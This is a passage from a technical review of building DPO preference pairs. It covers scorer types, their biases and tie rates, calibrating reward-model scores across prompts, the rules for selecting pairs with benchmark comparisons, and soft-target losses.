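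Repeated rounds also reduce diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply in all the runs with refreshed data, and adding a loss term to keep it high did not work reliably. The drop was smaller in chat. They could not tell whether offline training has the same effect, because they measured entropy on the training answers, which offline training takes from the unchanged starting model.

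Less diversity means fewer usable pairs. If a round of training raises the success rate on a prompt from 50% to 95%, the chance that four candidates include both a right and a wrong answer falls from 88% to 19%. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to preserve diversity by using the most unusual high-scoring candidate as the chosen answer and the most typical low-scoring one as the rejected answer.

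Errors in the scorer build up over rounds too. DPO starts from an ideal solution in which one round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference model and the scorer stays the same, $K$ rounds multiply it by $e^{Ks/\beta}$. Three rounds with beta at 0.1 then allow as much change as one round with beta at 0.033. If beta is 0.1 and the scorer overrates long answers by 0.05, one round multiplies their probability relative to equally good short answers by 1.65, and three rounds multiply it by 4.5.

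Real runs move toward the ideal solution without reaching it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3's average answer grew from 1,924 to 2,473 characters over two on-policy rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers lengthen throughout their online chat runs and attributed this to the reward model giving longer answers higher scores. They corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep, but this left the bias in the training pairs.

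## Scoring the candidates

The scorer's mistakes carry over into the pairs and labels. The table lists the main kinds of scorer, what each returns, and how much work it takes to score eight candidates for one prompt.

| Scorer | Output | Work for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A number for each answer | 8 passes through the model, with no text to generate |
| Language-model judge, grading | A mark for each answer | 8 generated verdicts |
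| Language-model judge, comparing | A winner for each pair | 28 comparisons, or 56 with both orders |
| Judge with a rubric | A mark for each criterion | 8 or more gradings, plus writing the checklist |
| Automatic checker | Right or wrong, or the share of tests passed | 8 text comparisons or program runs |
| Majority vote | Agrees or disagrees with the most common result | A count of the final results |
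| Implicit reward | A number for each answer | 16 passes, half of them through the reference model |
| People | Marks or preferences | 8 answers to read per rater |

### Reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its text output with a single number. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested such models and general language-model judges, mostly on picking the one good answer out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table compares the best reward model tested, which has only 8 billion parameters, with a strong general judge of the time.

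| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions ("answer without the letter u") | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Both models date from 2025, so the general judge's scores are weak evidence of how its successors would perform. The reward model's 98.4 for staying on topic also overstates its ability, because the bad answers in that part of the benchmark came from deliberately altered prompts. Candidates sampled from one model on one prompt are usually harder to tell apart.

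The benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks good answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the same model, and the benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. It predicted the results of PPO training less well. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher score didn't lead to better results, and reward models built from a different base model than the policy often did badly. They didn't repeat this test with DPO.

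### Why scores from different prompts are not comparable

Suppose a reward model scores eight candidates for each of two prompts, A and B. Prompt B is easier, and the generating model answers it well nearly every time.

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| B | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

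Training on comparisons usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Now add a constant $c(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to every score:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The constant cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore determines the differences between scores for the same prompt but not their overall level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of such a model arbitrary for each prompt.

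If a KTO pipeline marks every answer above 7.5 as desirable, one answer to prompt A passes, and so do all eight answers to prompt B. Another reward model might score every answer to prompt B two points lower. It would have the same training loss and rank the answers to each prompt in the same order, but no answer to prompt B would pass. The ranking within each prompt is meaningful, and so is the 5.8-point difference between the best and worst answers to prompt A. But the training gives no basis for concluding that the worst answer to prompt B (7.9) is better than the second-best answer to prompt A (7.4).

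In practice the level of a prompt's scores carries some information, since one network scores all the prompts and can learn which ones tend to get good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled human-rated answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. With six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged but also removes real differences between prompts.

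A fixed cut-off doesn't transfer between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in half of one dataset kept 46% to 60% of the answers in another, HelpSteer2. Human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. Three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers, so the problem isn't limited to models trained on comparisons.

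Calibration needs outside information about the level, such as human ratings of answers to some of the same prompts. A reward model can also learn the level during training if the loss compares each score with a rating, because adding a constant to the scores changes that loss. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave a small reward model the correct average rating for each prompt as an extra target, the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points higher, but its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% instead of 76.1%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that comparisons can also be made across prompts. Comparing an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B would constrain the difference between the two prompts' levels.

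It isn't known how much this affects the trained model. A preliminary fine-tuning test in *Poolwise* found no difference between filtering data with the original scores and with the corrected ones. DPO largely avoids the problem because both answers in a pair are for the same prompt.

### Grades, ties and averages

A language-model judge needs only written instructions, so it is easy to adapt to a new task, but it tends to give coarse scores. Rounding the scores for prompt B to whole numbers, with halves going up, gives six 9s and two 8s, so 16 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, compared with 4 of 28 for prompt A.

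Ties like these discard a lot of information in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and 67% of pairs tied. Picking the answer with the top grade achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge had looked better because its grades had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but much of this came from differences between prompts, and the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Anyone choosing a scorer for DPO should therefore measure its accuracy within prompts.

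A wider scale isn't a reliable remedy. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six language models and twelve people marked the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models' average mark agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied by task. The study allowed fractional marks on every scale, so it doesn't show how many ties there would be with only whole marks from 0 to 5.

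If the judge's token probabilities are available, the expected mark gives a finer score without extra calls to the judge. A judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 has an expected mark of 3.6. If they aren't available, one can average several marks per answer, but this doesn't separate answers that get the same mark every time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten marks per answer from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 27% of pairs still tied for one judge and 36% for the other. It is best to treat a tie as no preference, because software that sorts the candidates and pairs the first with the last will otherwise turn it into a random label.

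Averaging marks from one judge reduces its random variation but not errors it makes every time. Using different judges should help with those, but their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

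$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was ahead by 6.5 points. Pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes. Kohli identified the best judge from the correct answers, though, and a team without labelled examples wouldn't know which one to pick.

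A model's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether its errors mostly go one way. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an action on a phone, such as a tap or swipe, had worked and moved the task forward. GPT-5.2 recognised 95% of the invalid actions but only 51% of the valid ones. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a smaller model made for operating phones, recognised 58% of the invalid actions and 92% of the valid ones. If GPT-5.2 were used to label KTO data, it would mark about half of the valid actions undesirable.

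### Comparing answers directly

A judge that compares two answers side by side can detect differences it would miss when grading them separately. In Landesberg's test with two answers per prompt, direct comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for separate grading.

Comparing candidates takes more calls than grading them, however. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that ranking $n$ answers by comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 45 for ten candidates. Eight candidates need 28, so comparing every pair in both orders for 60,000 prompts takes about 3.4 million calls, while grading takes 480,000. A DPO pipeline that needs only the best and worst of the eight can find them with ten comparisons per prompt. It compares the candidates in four pairs, then runs one knockout among the winners to find the best and another among the losers to find the worst.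 This works only if the verdicts are consistent with each other.

The order of the answers can change a judge's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts from three small judges in 25%, 44% and 76% of cases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the summaries reversed the preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so the bias depended on the layout as well as the judge. The reversed pairs were hardly more alike than the others, so a similarity filter wouldn't catch them.

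Newer judges seem much less sensitive to answer order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions from DPO datasets and found that five language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict. Part of the difference may come from the material, as the summaries were closely matched and the DPO pairs had a known better answer. Candidates from a single model are probably more like the summaries. Order effects also vary in size between judges. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 142 order-dependent verdicts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which nearly always favoured the second summary.

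Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges and gave more consistent verdicts on repeated questions. However, all eight were sensitive to order, and an emotional tone could mislead them badly.

The usual safeguard is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the same answer wins twice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) does this and treats every other pair as unresolved. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge declare a draw and made it assess each criterion before deciding. These changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Among verdicts that were the same in both orders, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) appeared in at most 1.7% of the groups of three they could check. For the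 least steady judges, though, fewer than a quarter of the groups had three settled verdicts.

### Rubrics and combined scores

A rubric splits quality into separate criteria. For each image question, Yu and colleagues had several strong models draft a checklist and then merged the drafts. A judge marked each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 in three runs, and the researchers took the median. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3, and the score was the sum of the weighted marks.

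On five benchmarks of preferences between answers, the checklists raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.8%, about the same as GPT-5.4 without a checklist. Asking the same judge to reason step by step lowered its average accuracy to 69.2%. On one benchmark, the checklists reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

Adding up criteria can let minor merits outweigh a serious mistake. Here is an invented example, a question about how many people are in a photograph:

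| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right number | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Says where they are | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Describes what they are doing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the setting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Answer 1 wins even though its number is wrong. Yu and colleagues require a chosen answer to meet nearly all the essential criteria, which guards against this.

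The same problem arises when a pipeline adds scores from different scorers. Suppose it adds one point to the reward model's score when a checker finds the final result correct. On prompt A, a correct answer scored 4.8 rises to 5.8, still far below an incorrect one at 8.1. On prompt B, a correct answer scored 7.9 rises to 8.9 and overtakes an incorrect one at 8.8. The bonus has much more effect on prompt B because the scores there are closer together. If correctness matters most, it is safer to sort by the checker's result first and use the reward model only to break ties.

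Each criterion should keep at least three grades. With pass or fail, an answer that half meets a criterion looks the same as one that ignores it. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, proves a related result for judges used as a training signal. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, pass/fail verdicts can't reveal a change that moves all scores on a criterion proportionally towards or away from the pass mark. A third grade makes this change visible.

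More grades don't help when an irrelevant trait, such as a confident or flattering tone, raises the score on every criterion the way a real improvement would. Cole constructed two hypothetical models whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 points but whose grades had the same distribution. Ordinary training never produced such a case in the experiments, but the example shows why some checks have to come from outside the rubric.

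### Automatic checkers

A checker compares an answer's final result with a stored one, runs a program against unit tests, or tests whether a text follows a rule that can be checked by counting, such as a word limit. It takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score.

Automatic checkers make mistakes when they misread an answer or leave a case untested. A mathematics checker has to find the final result in the text and recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. Malik and colleagues found this step so unreliable that they checked every mathematics item in their benchmark by hand. Unit tests pass a wrong program if none of them covers the cases it gets wrong.

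A checker that reads only the final result also ignores how the model reached it. In the phone study by Guo and colleagues, for example, a model looks at screenshots from before and after an action, then writes the conditions for success, an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict. To build DPO pairs, the researchers sampled five responses for each of 880 actions. A response could be chosen if its verdict matched the human-reviewed label and rejected if it didn't. This gave 559 pairs.

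Nobody scored the conditions or explanations in these responses, and Guo and colleagues note that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Suppose the task is to set an alarm, and a tap opens the time picker. The right verdict is yes because the tap is a useful step. A response that says yes because the alarm is already set has misread the screen, but it still qualifies as chosen. DPO then raises the probability of the whole response, including the false explanation. The risk is high with yes-or-no verdicts because a random guess is right half the time. It is unknown how many of the 559 chosen responses had this fault.

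A long calculation with a numerical result is harder to get right by luck, so a correct result is better evidence of sound reasoning. When an answer is easy to guess, a rubric or judge can also check the explanation. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues' model got worse when they sorted answers by final result alone and better when they used checklists.

### The model's own votes and probabilities

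Without stored results, a pipeline can treat the most common final result among the candidates as correct. This majority vote takes almost no computation beyond the sampling, but it works only with short results that a program can match.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two sources of error. The sample may miss the model's most common answer, or that answer may be wrong. More samples help only with the first. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 5 samples is wrong 32% of the time, and the majority of 33 is wrong 12% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, these figures are 68% and 88%, so extra samples make the wrong label more likely. Even a large majority doesn't prove an answer correct, because a model can be consistently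 wrong. Majority voting therefore works best on questions the model already usually gets right, where it has less left to learn.

The implicit reward doesn't need an outside scorer either. After a round of DPO, a pipeline can use it to rank new candidates for the next round. It can't rank candidates for the first round, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and every candidate scores zero. It also omits the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so, like the score from a reward model trained on comparisons, it is offset by an unknown constant that depends on the prompt. A pipeline therefore can't use one cut-off for all prompts.

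There is little evidence on how accurate the implicit reward is. Yu and colleagues trained a model on pairs collected for a different family of models and concluded that the mismatch made the implicit reward less accurate. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO made it more accurate. They measured how well the reward ranked pairs during training, which is easier than ranking new candidates.

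### Human ratings

Developers usually measure other scorers against human ratings, but these are slow and expensive to collect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) states that a language-model judge costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator.

People also disagree with each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that the average of three ratings in HelpSteer2's training data has a reliability of 0.73, where 1 would mean no random disagreement. If the raters are interchangeable, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.47, and reaching 0.9 would take ten raters per answer. Extra people add more than extra models. In Kohli's study, human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine language models.

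At these prices, few teams could afford to have people rate 480,000 candidates. A few hundred prompts with several raters each are affordable, and enough to compare scorers within prompts and set a cut-off for KTO.

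## Turning scores into preference pairs

Eight scored candidates can form 28 pairs, but many make poor training material because the two answers are about equally good. A selection rule determines which pairs to keep, and the higher-scoring answer in each kept pair goes into the chosen column.

### The selection rules

The table applies five rules to the candidates for prompt A, which scored 8.1, 7.4, 7.2, 6.9, 6.0, 5.8, 4.8 and 2.3.

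| Rule | Procedure | Result for prompt A |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Pair the highest score with the lowest | 8.1 over 2.3 |
| Best against random | Pair the highest score with any other answer, picked at random | 8.1 over one of the other seven |
| Best against all | Pair the highest score with every other answer | 7 pairs, with gaps from 0.7 to 5.8 |
| Gap threshold | Keep every pair with at least a set score gap | 13 of the 28 pairs, for a gap of at least 2 |
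| Positions in the distribution | Pair the answer nearest to two standard deviations above the mean with the one nearest to two below | 8.1 over 2.3 |

The default is to pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one. Wan and colleagues did this with pools of 16 and dropped a prompt only if all its scores were identical. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues for pairing the best candidate with each of the others. Of all possible pairs among $K$ candidates, $2/K$ include the best candidate, or 25% for eight candidates. The remaining pairs add noise by comparing middling answers with each other.

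The gap threshold comes from Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the SFT model, scored them with a reward model, and kept a pair of answers $i$ and $j$ if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad r_i - r_j > \tau \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $r$ is the score, $\eta$ the threshold and $\tau$ a temperature that rescales the scores. With $\tau$ at 1, their thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. For prompt A they would keep 16, 13 and 11 pairs. For prompt B, whose scores run only from 7.9 to 9.2, they would keep none. The rule therefore takes many pairs from prompts with widely spread scores and skips prompts on which the model's answers are all about equally good.

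In seven of the 13 pairs for prompt A, the rejected answer is the one that scored 2.3, and in three of the 13, the chosen answer scored below the prompt's average. Yu and colleagues kept only the four pairs with the widest score gaps for each prompt and used each answer in at most two pairs. Choosing the widest gaps first under that limit pairs each of prompt A's two best answers (8.1 and 7.4) with each of its two worst (2.3 and 4.8).

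A threshold can also be gradual. *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts a pair with probability $e^{(\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/b}$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's gap, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap and $b$ is a setting. With $b$ at 1, the widest pair for prompt A is always accepted, a pair with a gap of 5.1 is accepted half the time, and one with a gap of 2.1 is accepted 2% of the time. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies each gap by the weight that DPO's gradient would give the pair and selects the pair with the largest product, which favours pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The true weight is the same for every pair at the start of training, so using it would just pair the best output with the worst. The method therefore uses a proxy for the weight.

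Choosing the answers nearest to two standard deviations above and below the mean differs from choosing the best and worst only in large pools. Prompt A's scores have a mean of 6.06 and a standard deviation of 1.72, which puts the two marks at 9.5 and 2.6, and the answers nearest to them are the best and the worst. The same happens with any eight candidates. If you measure each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, the squares of the eight distances add up to 8. The worst answer would be skipped only if it lay below −2 and another answer lay closer to −2, but the squares of those two distances alone would exceed 8. With normally distributed scores, the worst of about 30 answers is on average two standard deviations below the mean, so the two methods start to choose different answers at around that pool size. Among 200 answers, four or five typically fall below the lower mark.

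### How the rules compare in training

Khaki and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on preference pairs built with several rules, using 10,300 prompts from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

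| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| Every gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| Every gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| Every gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

The gap threshold gave better results, but the win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, and a larger set of pairs also means more training steps. To separate the effect of their method from that of extra training, Khaki and colleagues reduced the number of pairs to match the number of prompts, and they report that their method still led on MT-Bench.

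A separate test of theirs helps gauge the noise. They set the threshold to 0.85 and the temperature to 0.8, which keeps gaps above 1.39, just as a threshold of 0.80 does at temperature 1. The two datasets were practically the same, with 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, yet their win rates were 77.3% and 79.7%. Most of the differences in the table are not much bigger than this 2.4-point difference. The evidence on best against random is similarly weak. Best-against-random pairs scored lower than best-against-worst pairs on MT-Bench for both prompt sets they tried, but had a slightly higher win rate on the second set (69.9% against 69.2%). Pan and colleagues read these results as similar performance, while Khaki and colleagues read them as a win for best against worst.

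*ActiveUltraFeedback* found a much larger difference with answers from 30 other models. Training on a random pair for each prompt raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.6 points. Pairing the best of four answers with a random other answer raised it by 3.6, and pairing the best of all 30 with the worst raised it by 11.1. The advantage of best-against-worst pairs came from two benchmarks. They raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 28.9 points, compared with 7.7 for random pairs, and the TruthfulQA score by 15.0, compared with 5.6. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, they lowered the score by 1.6 points, while random pairs raised it by 2.8. The advantage should be smaller for on-policy pools, because 30 samples from one model differ in quality far less than answers from 30 models.

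Scoring 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the same study also tried scoring only two. It trained a small reward model as the data came in, used the model's predictions to pick two answers likely to differ widely in score, and had the judge score only those. The two versions of this method raised the average by 12.7 and 12.0 points, slightly more than scoring all 30 answers did.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which pairs a judge should label during online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. One method favoured prompts on which the policy's output was most uncertain and, among those, the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Its win rates were no better than those from random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses of the small Gemma-2B model, whose benchmark accuracy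 fell by 10 to 12 points on average with random pairs under two of the judges. These results aren't evidence against pairing the best-scored output with the worst, because the gaps came from the policy's own implicit reward, not from a scorer.

One reason to prefer wide gaps is that the scorer is more likely to rank the pair correctly. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) measured this with pairs for training a reward model. They trained a first model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, used it to label new pairs, then trained a second model on the human preferences and the new pairs together. The table gives the second model's agreement with held-out human preferences.

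| Added pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Two random answers | 70.2 |
| Best of 64 against a random answer | 69.5 |
| Best of 64 against the worst | 72.5 |

GPT-4's judgments, used to check the labels, matched more of them as the pool grew from 2 to 64 answers. Pace and colleagues also proved that if the first model's preference probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every pair, and at least one pair has a certain true order, then the best-against-worst label from an unlimited pool is right with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least 80%. The error limit is hard to meet, however, because it must also hold for the unusual answers that appear only in very large pools, and the rule selects those answers.

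### What best against worst teaches

A rule's effect on the policy follows from Pan and colleagues' formula for fully trained DPO, which reweights the reference model by $(\pi^+/\pi^-)^{1/\beta}$. To apply it, suppose the chosen answer is the best of $n$ candidates and the rejected answer is the worst of a separate pool of $n$. Let $F$ be the rank of an answer's score among all the answers the reference model would write for the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, $F$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for an answer sampled from the reference model.

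An answer with rank $F$ is the best of its pool if the other $n-1$ answers all rank lower, which has probability $F^{n-1}$. It is the worst if they all rank higher, which has probability $(1-F)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ answers could be the one in question, so

$$\pi^+(y\mid x) = n\,F^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad \pi^-(y\mid x) = n\,(1-F)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and the ratio of the two is

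$$\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)} = \left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{n-1}$$

The trained policy is therefore proportional to

$$\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{(n-1)/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Increasing the pool size or decreasing beta raises the exponent, which shifts probability towards the top-scoring answers. The next table gives the ratio for several rules, relative to an answer of median rank. The ratio for the gap threshold assumes normally distributed scores.

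| Rank of the answer | Random pair | Every pair at least 1 standard deviation apart | Best of 8 against random | Best of 8 against worst of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 17 |
| 75% | 3 | 7.9 | 17 | 2,187 |
| 90% | 9 | 54 | 61 | 4.8 million |

With beta at 0.1, the formula raises each of these numbers to the tenth power. Even random pairs then multiply the probability of an answer at the 60% rank, relative to the median answer, by about 58.

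When the best answer is paired with a random one, the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to $F^{(n-1)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the same as sampling $(n-1)/\beta + 1$ answers from the reference model and keeping the best. With eight candidates and a beta of 0.1, full training would match best-of-71 selection. When the best answer is instead paired with the worst, and beta is smaller than $n-1$, as it is in practice, the weights near the top rank add up to infinity, so the policy that minimises the loss puts all its probability on the highest scores.

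Except for the gap threshold, these formulas use only the ranks of the scores. If a reward model's scores were compressed or stretched without changing their order, pairing best against worst would select the same pairs, and the model would learn the same thing.

The derivation is weak because Pan and colleagues' theorem requires the best and worst answers to be independent, while real pipelines take both from one pool, where the best always scores higher than the worst. With two separate pools of two answers, the "best" of one scores lower than the "worst" of the other in one case out of six. With pools of eight, this happens once in 12,870 pairs. However rare, these reversals penalise a policy that separates high and low scores too strongly, but they never occur within a single pool.

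Without reversals, the loss has no minimum at any finite difference in implicit reward. If $m$ is that difference, the loss on a pair is 0.127 when $m$ is 2 and 0.007 when $m$ is 5, and the policy can always lower it further by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Beta doesn't prevent this, because it only sets how far apart the log-ratios must be for a given difference. With beta at 0.1, a difference of 5 needs log-ratios that are 50 apart.

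In practice, limited training stops the drift. The gradient weight shrinks as $m$ grows, learning rates are small, and many runs go through the data only once. The formulas above therefore show which way a rule pushes the policy, but the learning rate and number of steps affect how far the policy moves as much as beta does.

### Keeping the size of the gap

Standard DPO uses hard labels, which record only which answer won. Two other kinds of label keep some of the information in the scores. One is sampled, with the winner drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability. The other is a soft target, which uses that probability directly in the loss. The table compares them for two pairs from prompt A, assuming that the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

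| Label | 8.1 against 7.4 | 8.1 against 2.3 | Best difference in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 8.1 always wins | 8.1 always wins | None, the loss keeps falling |
| Drawn at random | 8.1 wins 67% of draws | 8.1 wins 99.7% of draws | 0.7 and 5.8, over many draws |
| Soft target | 0.67 | 0.997 | 0.7 and 5.8 |

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, train with soft targets. If $p$ is the target and $m$ the difference in implicit reward, the loss on a pair is

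$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad p = \sigma(\gamma \cdot \text{score gap})$$

where $\gamma$ converts the scorer's scale to the Bradley-Terry scale. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$. It reaches zero when $m$ equals $\gamma$ times the score gap, and past that point training pulls the two answers back together. At the start, when $m$ is zero, the pair with a gap of 0.7 gets about a third of the push that the pair with a gap of 5.8 gets.

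With soft targets, training to the minimum of the loss also gives the same policy whichever pairs are selected, provided they connect all the answers to each prompt. This is because an implicit reward equal to $\gamma$ times the score, plus a constant for the prompt, minimizes the loss on every pair at once. The resulting policy is the reference model times $e^{\gamma s/\beta}$, rescaled, which is the solution to the original reinforcement-learning problem. The selection still affects how quickly and how accurately training reaches this policy.

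Labels drawn at random have the same minimum on average but add noise, because each pair usually gets only one draw. They make sense as a model of human raters. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) use them this way to ask which pairs from a large pool are worth sending to people. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix, which measures how much the labels reveal about the differences that matter for the final policy.

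In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the difference between two answers is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer is preferred. A label on an evenly matched pair gives about 80 times as much information as one on a pair with a gap of 5.8, whose result is nearly certain. This is a reason to choose close pairs rather than pair the best answer with the worst, but Han and colleagues work in a different situation, with many candidates, no scores and a limited number of human labels. When a scorer has already rated every candidate, labeling a close pair by its scores adds no new information about how close the pair is, and a hard label treats the near-tie as a certainty.

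Kim and colleagues compared soft targets with ordinary DPO on two datasets of answers from other sources. The scores are from MT-Bench.

| Model and data | SFT | DPO, hard labels | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4's ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4's ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

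Soft targets made little difference with GPT-4's ratings but a substantial one with the Reddit votes, where hard labels left the larger model worse than before. Kim and colleagues had sampled the Reddit pairs evenly across score differences, so many pairs had close scores. Pairing the best response with the worst mostly avoids such pairs. On prompt A, the soft target would be 0.997, which is practically a hard label. On prompt B, where the largest gap is 1.3, it would be 0.79. Soft targets are therefore most useful when a pipeline keeps many pairs per prompt or has prompts whose scores are close together.

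Another option is to subtract the score gap inside the logistic function, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(m - \gamma \cdot \text{score gap})$. Pairs with a wider gap then need a larger $m$ to reach the same loss, and they get more weight at the start of training. But the loss still falls as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite $m$.

### When more candidates make the model worse

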